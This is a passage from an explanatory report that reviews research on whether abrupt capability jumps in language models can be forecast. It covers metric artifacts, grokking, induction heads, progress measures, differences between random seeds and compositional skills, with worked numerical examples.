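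The best-known reply, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023), argues that a sudden jump in scores can come from the scoring rule while the model itself improves steadily.

They start from the loss. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its loss per token falls smoothly as it grows. The probability p that it gives to the correct token is e raised to the power of minus the loss, so p rises smoothly towards 1. Now suppose a researcher gives credit only for an exact match, meaning that all L tokens of the answer are correct. If each token is right with probability p, independently of the others, the chances multiply, as they did for the steps of the laboratory plan:

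exact-match accuracy = pᴸ.

A different metric, token edit distance, counts how many tokens someone would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer. Its expected value is roughly L × (1 − p), which falls linearly as p rises. The table compares the two metrics for a ten-token answer.

| Chance of each token being right (p) | Loss per token | Exact-match accuracy (p¹⁰) | Expected wrong tokens |
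|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 3% | 3 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 60% | 0.5 |

Raising p from 0.5 to 0.7 removes two errors from the average answer and adds less than 3 percentage points to accuracy. Raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 removes two more errors and adds 32 points. Someone who saw only the accuracy column would think the model had suddenly learned the task.

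Small tests make the jump look more sudden. With p at 0.5, a model gets about one answer in a thousand completely right. It would score zero on a 100-question test about 91% of the time, and a reader would conclude that it couldn't do the task at all. Schaeffer and colleagues add that researchers often test too few large models, which is the problem with the Chinchilla results.

If this account is right, a forecaster can predict the jump from per-token loss while exact-match scores are still nearly flat. Suppose each tenfold increase in size halves the loss per token, and the forecaster has trained two models with losses of 0.69 and 0.35. Their exact-match scores on ten-token answers are 0.1% and 3%. A straight line through those scores predicts about 6% for the next model. Halving the loss again instead gives each correct token a probability of p = 0.84, which predicts a score of 18%, and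 one more halving predicts 42%. The small models' outputs contained the information needed to predict this rise, but exact-match scoring discarded most of it.

Multiple-choice tests produce a jump in another way. A model usually gets one point if it gives the correct option the highest probability, and zero otherwise. On a question with two options, a model whose probability for the correct one rises from 0.40 to 0.49 still gets zero, but at 0.51 it gets the full point. The Brier score, which here is the squared gap between 1 and the probability given to the correct option, goes from 0.36 to 0.26 to 0.24 without a jump.

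Schaeffer and colleagues concede that tokens are not independent. An early mistake in a sum often causes later ones. They defend the formula as an approximation whose curves resemble the published ones.

### Tests on GPT-3, BIG-bench and image models

They then tested the account on GPT-3 and its successor InstructGPT, using multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit numbers. With exact-match scoring, performance on answers of four or five digits appeared to jump with scale. When they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, performance improved smoothly. They also generated more test questions and found that every model scored above chance even on exact match. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as the formula predicts.

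The experiment scored the same outputs with each metric, so the change of metric must account for the change in the curve's shape. The experiment is weaker evidence that the underlying improvement was smooth, because only four model sizes were publicly available and the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next largest. Four points can look smooth even if ability jumped abruptly somewhere between the two largest models.

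"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" examines which BIG-bench metrics the claimed jumps appeared under, because most models' outputs were private and couldn't be rescored. If the jumps came from the models, they should appear under all reasonable metrics. By the breakthroughness formula, at most 5 of 39 metrics showed any jumps. In Wei's hand-made list, 4 metrics did, and two of those, exact match and multiple-choice grading, accounted for over 92% of the cases.

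That 92% would be stronger evidence with a baseline, because if researchers scored most BIG-bench tasks with those two metrics, most jumps would appear under them whatever the cause. Schaeffer and colleagues partly answer this by noting that many tasks have several metrics. They also had access to LaMDA's outputs, so they could test directly whether the choice of metric created the jumps. On tasks where LaMDA seemed to jump under multiple-choice grading, the jump disappeared under the Brier score.

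Chance may explain some of the remaining cases. BIG-bench has at least 220 tasks by one count, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, which makes about 88,000 possible curves. Noise alone would make a few of them look like breakthroughs.

In their last test, they created jumps on purpose. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. Then they redefined success as the share of photographs with an error below a chosen cutoff, and the new score rose sharply at a certain size. They got the same effect with networks that recognise handwritten characters, by giving credit only when a network classified every character in a set correctly. This shows that a metric can produce a jump in a field where, as far as they knew, nobody had reported one, but not that metrics produced any particular jump in language models.

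The paper concludes only that some of the claimed abilities appear to be mirages, and it allows that language models may have real emergent abilities. In an interview for Stanford HAI's *AI’s Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), Schaeffer made a broader claim than the experiments support, saying of artificial general intelligence that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming".

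### Jumps that remain under smoother metrics

Wei and colleagues had anticipated the reply in 2022 and tested a version of it. They scored three BIG-bench tasks with metrics that give partial credit for imperfect text, and performance still jumped on all three. But the metrics included BLEU and ROUGE, which compare overlapping words and phrases, and Schaeffer and colleagues later showed in simulations that both change sharply when the error rate per token changes slightly. Because a metric can give partial credit and still change sharply, the test is weaker evidence against the reply than it seems.

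In a better test, Wei and colleagues measured loss on six emergent tasks and found that it improved even among small models whose accuracy stayed near chance, which supports the mirage account. However, on the three tasks that required written answers, the loss curves also bent at about the model size where accuracy began to rise sharply. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, a later reply to critics, Wei singles out the task of converting phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling, where the bend is large and would have been hard to predict. A forecaster who extended the earlier loss trend would have underestimated the improvement.

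On the other three tasks, which were multiple-choice, loss fell on both the correct and the incorrect answers. Wei and colleagues explain that larger models gave fewer extreme probabilities. Suppose a model answers two-option questions at random but with great confidence, giving the correct option 99% half the time and 1% the other half. Its average loss on the correct answers is 2.31. A second model that gives every option 50% has a loss of 0.69. It is much better calibrated, but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. In the real tasks, accuracy rose sharply at the scale where the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers began to separate, and the smoothly falling loss on the correct answers did not indicate what that scale would be.

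*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports results that conflict even more directly with the mirage account. The study plotted the performance of models saved at different points in training against their pre-training loss, using MMLU and C-Eval, a Chinese-language exam. It measured performance by accuracy, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score. All three improved sharply once the loss dropped below a certain level, even though using the Brier score had removed LaMDA's jumps on BIG-bench.

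The finding could still help forecasters. If the same level of loss marks the turning point for different models, a scaling law can predict when the next model will reach it. But forecasters have to find that level first, which normally requires a model that has already passed it.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) write in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that 8% of BIG-bench datasets with high breakthroughness remain emergent, and they credit Schaeffer and colleagues. This figure is not evidence that any abilities remained emergent under a continuous metric. It seems to come from subtracting 92% from 100%, but the 92% is the share of jumps that appeared under exact match or multiple-choice grading. The rest appeared under two other metrics, which Schaeffer told Stanford HAI were also sharp.

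Zhao and colleagues' own experiments are better evidence. They trained many copies of the same model with different random seeds, and on some tasks the copies split into two groups, one that had learned the skill and one that hadn't. The split appeared even when the researchers measured loss instead of accuracy. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous abrupt changes in several continuous measures of small models. A recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not others.

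Schaeffer and colleagues also discuss a rival explanation, in which the scaling law changes slope at some size. They accept that both explanations could be true, for different abilities. A forecaster who had only the small models would find it hard to tell which explanation applied to a given ability. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends checking whether a jump remains when the metric changes, when the prompt changes, and when easy and hard questions are examined separately. Those checks can identify a metric artifact, but most need a model that already shows the jump.

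### Hazards that are all or nothing

Even when a smoother metric removes the jump, the sharper metric may matter more. Wei gives the example of asking a chatbot for 15 + 23. The user wants 38, and 37 is hardly more useful than −2.591, even though it is closer. Any rule for giving partial credit would be arbitrary.

The point is stronger for some dangerous abilities. A program meant to break into a computer either gets access or doesn't, and one wrong instruction can make it fail completely. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that for general abilities people ultimately care about the nonlinear metric, and that it is unclear whether a linear one can predict it. For tasks such as writing code that passes its tests, there may be no obvious smooth alternative. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best metric depends on what people want, and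 say they know of no study of whether human judgement of a model's work also has thresholds.

A jump in the sharp metric can also happen quickly in calendar time. The largest GPT-3 used about 14 times the training compute of the 13-billion-parameter version and scored 80% on three-digit addition, compared with 8% for the smaller model. If effective compute grows tenfold to thirtyfold a year, a 14-fold increase takes nine to fourteen months. A company that waited for the first clear successes before starting a year of work on safeguards might finish too late.

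But exact match on a single attempt isn't always the right measure of danger either. An attacker can often try again, and in many cases can tell whether an attempt worked. A model with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a thousand independent attempts. The 2023 reply also showed that some models with apparent scores of zero were succeeding occasionally, which may be enough to do harm if each attempt takes little time or money.

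Other hazards come in degrees. If a person can spot and correct the errors in a model's instructions, instructions with one error are more useful than instructions with five, and the number of errors measures the hazard better than exact match does. So whether the smooth metric is relevant depends on how someone would use the output.

### Drawing the curve before the jump

Schaeffer and colleagues predicted how a change of metric would alter known results from existing models. They did not make and check the kind of prediction a forecaster needs, which would use a set of small models to forecast the exact-match score of a larger one before anyone had trained it.

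Wei's test for the whole debate is whether a smooth substitute metric lets anyone predict the sharp one. Wei thought such a metric would be very significant but had seen no substantial evidence that one existed. In the 2022 work, loss on the six emergent tasks improved before accuracy did, but this didn't let the researchers predict where the jumps would come. Wei contrasts GPT-4's loss, which OpenAI predicted from models with a thousandth of the compute, with abilities that nobody could predict even from models with half the compute. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, similarly objected in Quanta Magazine that the reply gives no way to know in advance which metrics will improve abruptly, or when.

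The Google DeepMind report raises the same concern about hindsight as CSET. BIG-bench alone has some 40 metrics, so finding one that rises smoothly through a known jump is not very surprising. But before the jump, some of the other metrics may also have been rising smoothly on tasks where no jump ever came, so a forecaster would have had to know which ones to trust.

Wei notes that on some tasks, scores got worse over several increases in model size and then rose sharply. Anyone who extended the trend from the middle of such a curve, however carefully, would have predicted the wrong direction. Wei doubts that a new metric would make these curves look predictable, but that is a guess about metrics nobody had tried.

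The objection about hindsight was stronger in 2023 than it is now. Van Adrichem and colleagues used tests with hints to forecast larger models' unaided scores from smaller models, the kind of test Wei had asked for, and this reduced the error considerably. Their method required existing problems, and the next argument concerns cases where there are none.

### The athlete and the hurdle

In *Emergent abilities and grokking*, on the blog Windows on Theory, the computer scientist Boaz Barak argues that both sides can be right. He gives the example of an athlete learning to jump over a one-metre hurdle. The height the athlete can reach rises steadily with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises steeply.

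Suppose the athlete's average jump is 80, 90, 100 and 110 cm in four successive months, and individual jumps vary around the average with a standard deviation of 5 cm. The chance of clearing a 100 cm hurdle is then about 0.003%, 2%, 50% and 98%. The athlete improved steadily, but someone who only counted successful jumps would see almost none for two months and then a rapid rise. The change is also real, since the athlete can now clear a hurdle that was out of reach before.

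A coach who knew the height of the hurdle could forecast all this with a tape measure. Barak thinks AI forecasters are often in a worse position. Many real tasks, especially those that involve reasoning, require several things to go right together, and people may not know how to divide such a task into simpler parts they could measure until something has solved it. Barak concludes that even someone who could predict a model's loss exactly might be unable to say which tasks it would solve that a model with a tenth of the compute could not.

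This is a claim about what people know, which can vary by task. For addition, the parts are obvious because each digit is one. For a new kind of attack on a computer network, experts might list some of the parts and miss others. They might also measure the right skill but misjudge how much of it the attack requires.

### Which premise falls

The reply refutes premise 3. Even when a small model scores zero, its token probabilities, near misses and rare successes are evidence about the ability, and for arithmetic and some BIG-bench tasks they show steady improvement while the score stays flat. Premise 2 is also weaker than it looked, because some of the zeros came from tests with too few questions. Together these points refute the claim that such jumps are unforecastable in principle, because the claim ignored evidence that anyone with access to the models could have collected.

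Premise 1 survives this reply because, on the scores people often care about, abilities do go from almost absent to reliable over a modest increase in scale. In some cases continuous metrics change abruptly too. The reply also gives no general method for choosing a metric before the jump. Instead of extending a flat line, forecasters have to know what to measure, which is easier for an arithmetic problem than for a danger that nobody has yet described.

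## Abrupt learning during training and chance differences between runs

The jumps in the previous argument came from comparing finished models of different sizes. An ability can also appear abruptly while a single model is training, with its size and data unchanged. *From Approximation to Emergence* distinguishes the two cases by plotting test performance against the number of training steps, each a round of small adjustments to the model's parameters.

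A forecaster who watches a training run has more evidence than one who compares finished models. The developer can save copies of the model, called checkpoints, as often as they like, then test them and examine their parameters. But testing alone may not help much. If an ability can appear after a little extra training, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns, tests of earlier checkpoints give only limited assurance about the finished model.

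### Grokking

The best-known case is grokking, which Power, Burda and colleagues described in *Grokking* (2022). They trained small networks on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock, so 9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour clock. One network saw half the answers in the division table for a 97-hour clock and had to fill in the rest. It got nearly all the answers it had seen right within 1,000 training steps. Its accuracy on the unseen answers barely improved until step 100,000 and became near-perfect only at about step 1,000,000.

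A developer who stopped at 50,000 steps would reasonably have concluded that the network had memorised its half of the table and learned nothing general. Training for longer doesn't guarantee generalisation, because on some operations the networks never generalised in the time allowed, even when trained on 95% of the table. While the score is flat, nobody can tell from it whether the network will eventually generalise.

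The length of the delay follows a pattern. On a task about rearranging five objects, with 25% to 30% of the table available for training, each one-point reduction in that share lengthened the median delay by 40% to 50%. Going from 30% to 25% would therefore make the delay five to eight times as long. With a few such measurements, a forecaster could roughly estimate the next delay.

Some of the abruptness also comes from plotting training steps on a logarithmic axis. Power and colleagues used one, which gives the stretch from 100,000 to 1,000,000 steps the same width as the stretch from 100 to 1,000. In actual steps, the rise may have taken up most of the run. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* instead plotted raw steps for a 3.6-million-parameter model trained on Shakespeare. Abrupt changes still appeared when the model's output went from random fragments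 to coherent words.

Grokking also depends on the training setup. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced it in networks trained on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic tasks like those Power and colleagues used.

### Induction heads

Ordinary language models go through an abrupt change too, which involves induction heads. Attention heads are components that let a model use earlier tokens to predict the next one, and induction heads are attention heads that continue repeated patterns. If an article has mentioned "Marta Quill" and the word "Marta" appears again, an induction head raises the probability of "Quill", even if the name never occurred in the training data.

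This takes two heads in successive layers. The first, a previous-token head, labels each token with the one before it, so "Quill" is labeled "preceded by Marta". When "Marta" comes up again, the second, the induction head, finds a token with that label and copies it.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 models through training. They measured how well each model used earlier text by comparing its loss on the 50th token of a passage with its loss on the 500th. Before about 2.5 billion tokens of training, the loss on the 500th token was lower by less than 0.15. By 5 billion tokens the gap was about 0.4, and it stayed there. This means that a typical model at first gave the correct 500th token at most 16% more probability than the correct 50th, and later gave it about 49% more. Induction heads formed during the same period, and the overall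 loss curve had a small bump then.

Models with only one layer, which cannot chain two heads together, showed none of this. When Olsson and colleagues altered the design so that one layer was enough, these models made the improvement too. Removing the induction heads from small models greatly reduced their use of earlier text. For the large models, the evidence is only correlational and rests on as few as 15 checkpoints per run.

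The ability appeared suddenly in each run, but at about the same point in training for models of very different sizes. Anyone who had watched a few small models train could have made a good estimate of when it would appear in the next one.

### Hidden progress on sparse parity

A long flat stretch could mean that training is a blind search and that the jump comes when it happens to find the answer. If so, examining the parameters before the jump would reveal nothing. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) tested this idea in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, using a task that seems well suited to blind search.

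In the sparse parity task, the network receives a random string of, say, 50 bits and must report whether the number of ones in three secret positions is odd or even. A rule that uses only two of the three positions is right half the time, no better than guessing, so the score stays at chance for a long time and then improves rapidly.

Three positions can be chosen from 50 in 19,600 ways, so about 50 in a million blind searchers would pick the right set on their first try. Barak and colleagues ran a million trials on tasks of this kind, and no network succeeded far ahead of the typical time. If the networks were searching blindly, a wider network would act like many searchers working at once, but widening the networks sped up learning much less than this would imply.

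Their mathematical analysis explains why. They proved that, in certain simple networks, training gradually strengthens the connections to the secret positions from the start. For one idealised design, they also proved that the error rate stays at 49% or higher for nearly all of the training time. Most of the learning happens while the score is flat, before a short final stretch of visible improvement.

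A progress measure is a quantity that changes steadily during such a flat stretch, so it can warn of the jump. Barak and colleagues used the largest distance any parameter had moved from its starting value, which anyone can calculate during the run without knowing the secret positions. They used it to show that progress was occurring, but did not test how accurately it predicts when the jump will happen.

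### How a network learned to add on a clock

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a grokking network computed its answers. They trained a one-layer network to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of all possible sums.

The network turned each number into an angle. At frequency k, the number a becomes the angle 2πka/113, which the network stores as a sine and a cosine. To add a and b it combines these using identities from school trigonometry, such as

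cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

It then scores every possible answer c as cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct sum.

One frequency barely separates the correct answer from some wrong ones. At k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, almost as high as the correct one. The network therefore used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 in total, while the answer that is wrong by 8 scores about 1.4.

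Several checks support this account. Formulas of this kind, with fitted weights, explained 95% of the variation in the network's outputs. Nanda and colleagues also found that the loss rose considerably when they deleted any one of the five frequencies, and fell by 70% when they deleted everything except those five.

They then used this knowledge to build two progress measures. Restricted loss is the network's loss when only the five key frequencies are kept, so it shows how well the trigonometric method works alone. Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples when those frequencies are removed, so it shows how well the network can do by memorization. The table gives both measures by epoch (one pass through the training data).

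| Phase | Epochs | Loss on unseen sums | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | High and flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

The network developed the general method over 8,000 epochs, while its performance on unseen sums stayed flat. Performance jumped when the network lost its memorised answers. Weight decay, a training rule that keeps shrinking the parameters, favoured the general method because that method works with smaller parameters than memorisation requires.

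### Measures built after the jump

Tracking restricted loss would have given an observer thousands of epochs of warning, but Nanda and colleagues calculated it using five key frequencies taken from the finished network. Someone watching the run could not have calculated it the same way, because they would not have known which five of the 56 candidate frequencies to use, and there are about 3.8 million possible combinations. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they could not predict when the jump would come. Their measure of how strongly the network concentrates on a few frequencies doesn't require the finished network, but it rose sharply only during cleanup, when the jump was already happening.

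The measures also don't transfer easily to other tasks. In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024), the measure that best tracked progress on modular addition differed from the one that best tracked modular multiplication. If two tasks this similar need different measures, developing a measure of progress toward planning a cyberattack will probably take a lot of separate work. It may also require a model that can already plan one.

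The early progress measures show that changes occur before a jump, but they aren't forecasts. A forecast needs a measure chosen beforehand, a stated date, and a record of how often that measure gives false alarms.

### Forecasts made in advance

Theory can predict when a network will learn some skills. In *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) trained a network on five sparse parity tasks, some of which came up more often than others. They fitted one constant to a network learning a single task and used it to predict when a network would learn each of the five. In their model, a skill that comes up a tenth as often takes ten times as long to learn. The predictions matched well over training time, but results varied a lot when they changed the network's size instead. A forecaster would also need a complete list of the skills and their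 frequencies, which nobody has for ordinary text.

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, derived how long an induction head takes to appear in a simplified network. The time grows with the square of the length of text the network processes at once, so doubling that length should quadruple the time.

Other researchers look for warning signs during the run. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) tested a signal based on how the loss responds to changes in the parameters. The signal preceded grokking in 14 of the 15 runs that grokked on one task and 11 of 12 on another. But each task had only one run that never grokked, which is far too few to measure false alarms. The signal's timing also varied, appearing at step 1,000 in one run and step 13,500 in another with the same learning rate. *Distributional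 Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) included 12 runs that didn't grok. It recommends reporting lead time together with the false-alarm rate, since lead time depends on the chosen threshold.

The most thorough test so far is in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026). Howe trained 30 small language models with identical settings but different random seeds, the numbers that fix the chance elements of a training run, such as the starting parameters and the order of the data. Induction appeared between step 5,650 and step 7,400, depending on the run. Howe set an alarm to go off when the previous-token head, the first half of the two-part mechanism, reached a certain strength. The alarm went off a median of 975 steps before induction appeared, and the runs triggered it in almost exactly the order in which they learned induction. A rule based on the training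 loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps' warning.

Howe then fixed the rule before testing it on new models, predicting that the ability would arrive 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm. The prediction was right in all 10 runs with a different model and data mix, and in 9 of 10 with a different artificial language.

In one further experiment, Howe built a language in which attending to the previous token was useful for reasons other than induction, then blocked the models from learning induction. The alarm went off in all ten runs, but the ability never appeared. Requiring a second signal, an early trace of copying in the model's behaviour, eliminated these false alarms. In another experiment, halving the learning rate more than doubled the gap between alarm and ability. Howe therefore replaced the fixed gap with a ratio, predicting that the ability would arrive at about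 1.19 times the alarm step. This rule was right in all five runs of another test with new settings.

A ratio gives less warning the earlier an ability appears. In a 90-day training run, if an ability appears on day 80 and the ratio holds, the alarm comes almost 13 days earlier. But according to Olsson and colleagues, induction heads in large models form 1% to 2% of the way through training. At 2%, the ability would appear after 43 hours and the alarm would come about seven hours before it.

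The results cover one simple ability in small models, and researchers had known its precursor since 2022. Most dangerous abilities have no known precursor. Howe could also make comparisons with runs in which the ability could not form, whereas the developer of a leading model usually has only one run. Howe's experiments with grokking suggest caution about general-purpose alarms too. One alarm that did not require knowledge of the task seemed to give 34,200 steps' warning, but it failed on new runs because it had mostly been detecting a change Howe had made to the training.

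### A transition without a precursor

Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, argue that some transitions happen without warning. They studied how a single attention layer learns to copy the previous token. With little training data, the best solution is to attend to all tokens equally. Above a critical amount of data, copying becomes the best solution, and the network switches to it without passing through anything in between. They call the onset of copying "intrinsically unpredictable from observable quantities". In a simplified type of attention, the same ability develops gradually and an observer can track it.

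The previous-token head does this copying, and Howe's alarm depends on that head. Even if the head is a reliable sign that induction will follow, the head itself may appear without warning. At some point, there may be no earlier precursor.

But Lavie and colleagues also derived a formula for the critical amount of data, and it closely matched their experiments. Someone who knows the theory can therefore predict the transition without a warning signal, so the lack of a signal doesn't make an event unforecastable in principle. However, their network has one layer and one task, and nobody has a comparable formula for a dangerous ability in a large model.

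### One model, 200 seeds

The discussion so far has been about when an ability appears within a run, but Zhao and colleagues found that copies of the same model differed in whether it appeared at all.

Zhao and colleagues tested small networks on two tasks, using longer examples than the networks had seen in training. In the counting task, a network learns to count from one number to another in sequences of up to 30 numbers and is tested on sequences of 60. In the addition task, it trains on numbers of up to 35 digits and is tested on 40-digit numbers. Researchers usually train one network at each size, but Zhao and colleagues trained 250 for counting and 200 for addition, identical except for the random seed.

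At many sizes the results formed two clusters, with some networks scoring high and others failing almost completely. The usual graph of score against size therefore depended heavily on chance, rising smoothly for some seeds and jumping sharply for others, although every network had the same data and settings. The most common score jumped at a certain size, while the average score and the share of successful networks mostly rose gradually.

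Suppose networks of four increasing sizes have a 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% chance of success, and that successful networks score 90 and failures score 5. The average score then rises steadily with size, from 22 to 39, 56 and 73. A laboratory that trains one network at each size sees only a 5 or a 90 each time. It has a 54% chance of seeing the score jump once and stay high, with the jump at any of three sizes, and a 39% chance of seeing the score fall from one size to the next at least once.

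In the counting task, average accuracy fell over a range of widths before it rose again. Over that range, the networks that succeeded kept improving, but fewer networks succeeded. The same thing might explain some of the tasks Wei noted, on which scores fell as models got larger and then rose sharply, but nobody has trained enough copies of those large models to find out.

For addition, the clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues scored each answer by the loss on its worst token, a measure that changes smoothly as a network improves. This is a bigger problem for the metric reply than a steep curve would be, because a smoother score does not show which cluster the next run will land in.

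### Relearning a multiple-choice exam

Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues approximated it with two of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, which have 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. They reset the weights in the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, then trained the models further on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions. In the main experiment, they did this 80 times for each mixture, with different random values each time.

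When MMLU questions made up 5% of the data, most copies of the smaller model scored near zero. At 10%, the copies split into two clusters, one scoring near zero and the other 25% or more. Above 20%, all 80 copies scored at about the level of guessing or better. The larger model's copies didn't split at 10%, and all of them scored around or above 25%.

The split at 10% also appeared in the loss on the exam. It was too pronounced to attribute to sampling noise, since a single cluster would produce a split like it less than one time in a thousand. But the training loss of the 80 copies formed one smooth cluster, so a developer who watched only training loss would not have known that the copies differed in any important way.

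The clusters differed mainly in whether a model had learned the multiple-choice format, which makes the result less dramatic. Guessing on MMLU gives 25%, so a score near zero means that the model failed to produce valid answers. The models had also learned a great deal before the researchers reset two of their parts, so they were recovering an ability rather than gaining it for the first time.

### Minimum capacity and the size at which a jump appears

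In the addition task, no network with fewer than three layers did well on the longer sums. At three layers, some succeeded, and the two clusters appeared immediately. Zhao and colleagues call this point the minimum capacity for the task. Most networks succeeded only at a larger size. A researcher who trained one network per size would probably have seen the jump at that larger size and mistaken it for the minimum.

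In counting tasks, networks with one layer were almost perfect on sequences of the lengths they were trained on but failed on longer ones, however wide the networks were.

A forecaster who treats the visible jump as the minimum capacity will therefore expect the ability too late, because any earlier model above the true minimum has some chance of having it. If 5% of runs succeed at a certain size, a researcher would need 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, which would be enough to show that models of that size can have the ability. Below the minimum, extra runs don't help. A small model's failure is thus weak evidence that models of its size can't do something.

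### Whether differences between seeds are chance

If a developer repeats a training run with the same seed, code and data, the result should be the same, provided the hardware also performs every calculation in the same order, which large clusters of chips do not guarantee. Under those conditions the seed determines the outcome, but nobody knows how to work out the outcome from the seed without doing the training. Before the run, a forecaster can only give a probability.

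Barak and colleagues found that networks with the same starting parameters learned sparse parity at about the same time, even when they saw different data. The timing varied widely between networks with different starting parameters. In principle, then, someone might learn to tell from the starting parameters which networks will learn the task early. Starting parameters probably don't matter this much everywhere, since Zhao and colleagues cite a 2020 study of fine-tuning in which the order of the data mattered just as much.

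Information from partway through a run also reduces the uncertainty. Howe's 30 models acquired induction at points spread over 1,750 steps, and nobody could tell before training which would be early or late. After the alarm, Howe could narrow each model's acquisition to a 300-step window. The uncertainty from variation between seeds is therefore irreducible only for forecasts made before training, and only as long as nobody finds a better way to read the starting parameters.

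Even before training, a forecaster can estimate the chance of success. If that chance is p, the yes-or-no outcome has an irreducible variance of p × (1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 50%, 0.09 at 90% and less than 0.01 at 99%. Luck matters most in the middle range, where a model has passed the minimum capacity but doesn't yet succeed reliably. Suppose the chance of success climbs from 10% to 90% over a tenfold increase in effective compute. At the growth rates given earlier, of tenfold to thirtyfold a year, developers would pass through that range in eight to twelve months. An unlucky seed would then delay an ability by months rather than years.

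It is hard to estimate p for a model that will be trained only once. A forecaster can measure the success rate of small models by training many of them, but then has to extrapolate that rate to the larger model. Zhao and colleagues show that the rate often changes smoothly, which makes this more promising than extrapolating from single runs. But the rate can also stay at zero until models reach the minimum capacity, and a forecaster who has seen only zeros can't tell from them where that point is.

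Other results in the same work suggest that luck can still matter in large models, despite the MMLU result at 10%. Copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter model also split into clusters when MMLU questions made up a smaller share of the training data, although those tests used only 20 copies per mixture. In a grammar experiment, networks learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted both a correct rule and a wrong one. Given "The dog that can't swim can run", the correct rule produces "Can the dog that can't swim run?", while the wrong one moves the first auxiliary verb, "can't". Networks with three layers mostly scored around 70%. Networks with six layers were individually more consistent but still differed from one another, with most of the 80 copies scoring 100% and a few scoring zero.

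These models are all far smaller than leading ones, and the largest had only two parts reset, so even a guess about frontier models would go beyond this evidence. But copies disagreed most when the relevant examples were scarce, which suggests that if chance still matters in very large models, it is most likely to matter for skills that are rare in their training data. Some dangerous skills may well be among them.

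Luck also matters less when several developers are training similar models. If each of five developers has an independent 30% chance of producing a model with a certain ability, the chance that at least one of them does is 83%. A government can therefore forecast whether the ability will exist somewhere much more easily than any one developer can forecast whether its own model will have it, even though nobody could say which developer will produce it.

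## Hazardous skills built from weak subskills

The last two sections mostly concerned single skills, such as adding numbers or continuing a repeated pattern. Many dangerous tasks require composite skills, in which several subskills have to succeed together or in sequence. A network attacker, for instance, has to find weaknesses, keep track of what each attempt revealed, and recover from mistakes. The argument that such hazards are unforecastable has four premises:

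1. A hazard needs several subskills at once.
2. Each subskill can look weak on its own and improve smoothly.
3. The combination can go abruptly from almost never working to usually working.
4. Nobody can list every hazardous combination beforehand.

The first three premises would make it hard to predict when a known hazard will appear, and the fourth would leave some hazards out of the forecast entirely.

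### Why a combination arrives late

Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, offer a simple model of premise 3. Suppose a task needs n subskills, and at each training step a model has a probability p of acquiring any subskill it still lacks. After t steps, it has a given subskill with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵗ. If the subskills are independent and the model never forgets one, the chance that it has all of them is

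P = (1 − (1 − p)ᵗ)ⁿ.

The critical time t* is when this chance reaches some chosen level P*:

t* = ln(1 − P*^(1/n)) / ln(1 − p).

The table gives critical times for p = 1%.

| Subskills needed | Step at which P = 10% | Step at which P = 50% | Step at which P = 90% | Chance of having each subskill when P = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 69 | 229 | 10% |
| 10 | 157 | 269 | 454 | 79% |
| 100 | 376 | 495 | 682 | 98% |

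Requiring ten times as many subskills delays the halfway point by only about 200 steps. The rise from 10% to 90% takes 219 steps for one subskill and 306 for a hundred, so the combined skill rises more slowly. It looks abrupt because a long flat stretch comes first. On a logarithmic axis, like the one in the grokking plots, the rise would look even steeper.

The last column is a problem for premise 2. By the time an AI succeeds at a ten-part combination one time in ten, it succeeds at each part 79% of the time. Under these assumptions, skills must become strong before they combine into a reliable hazard, and anyone who tests them can see them improve. Testers may still miss the danger, because each skill can have many harmless uses.

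### One slow skill

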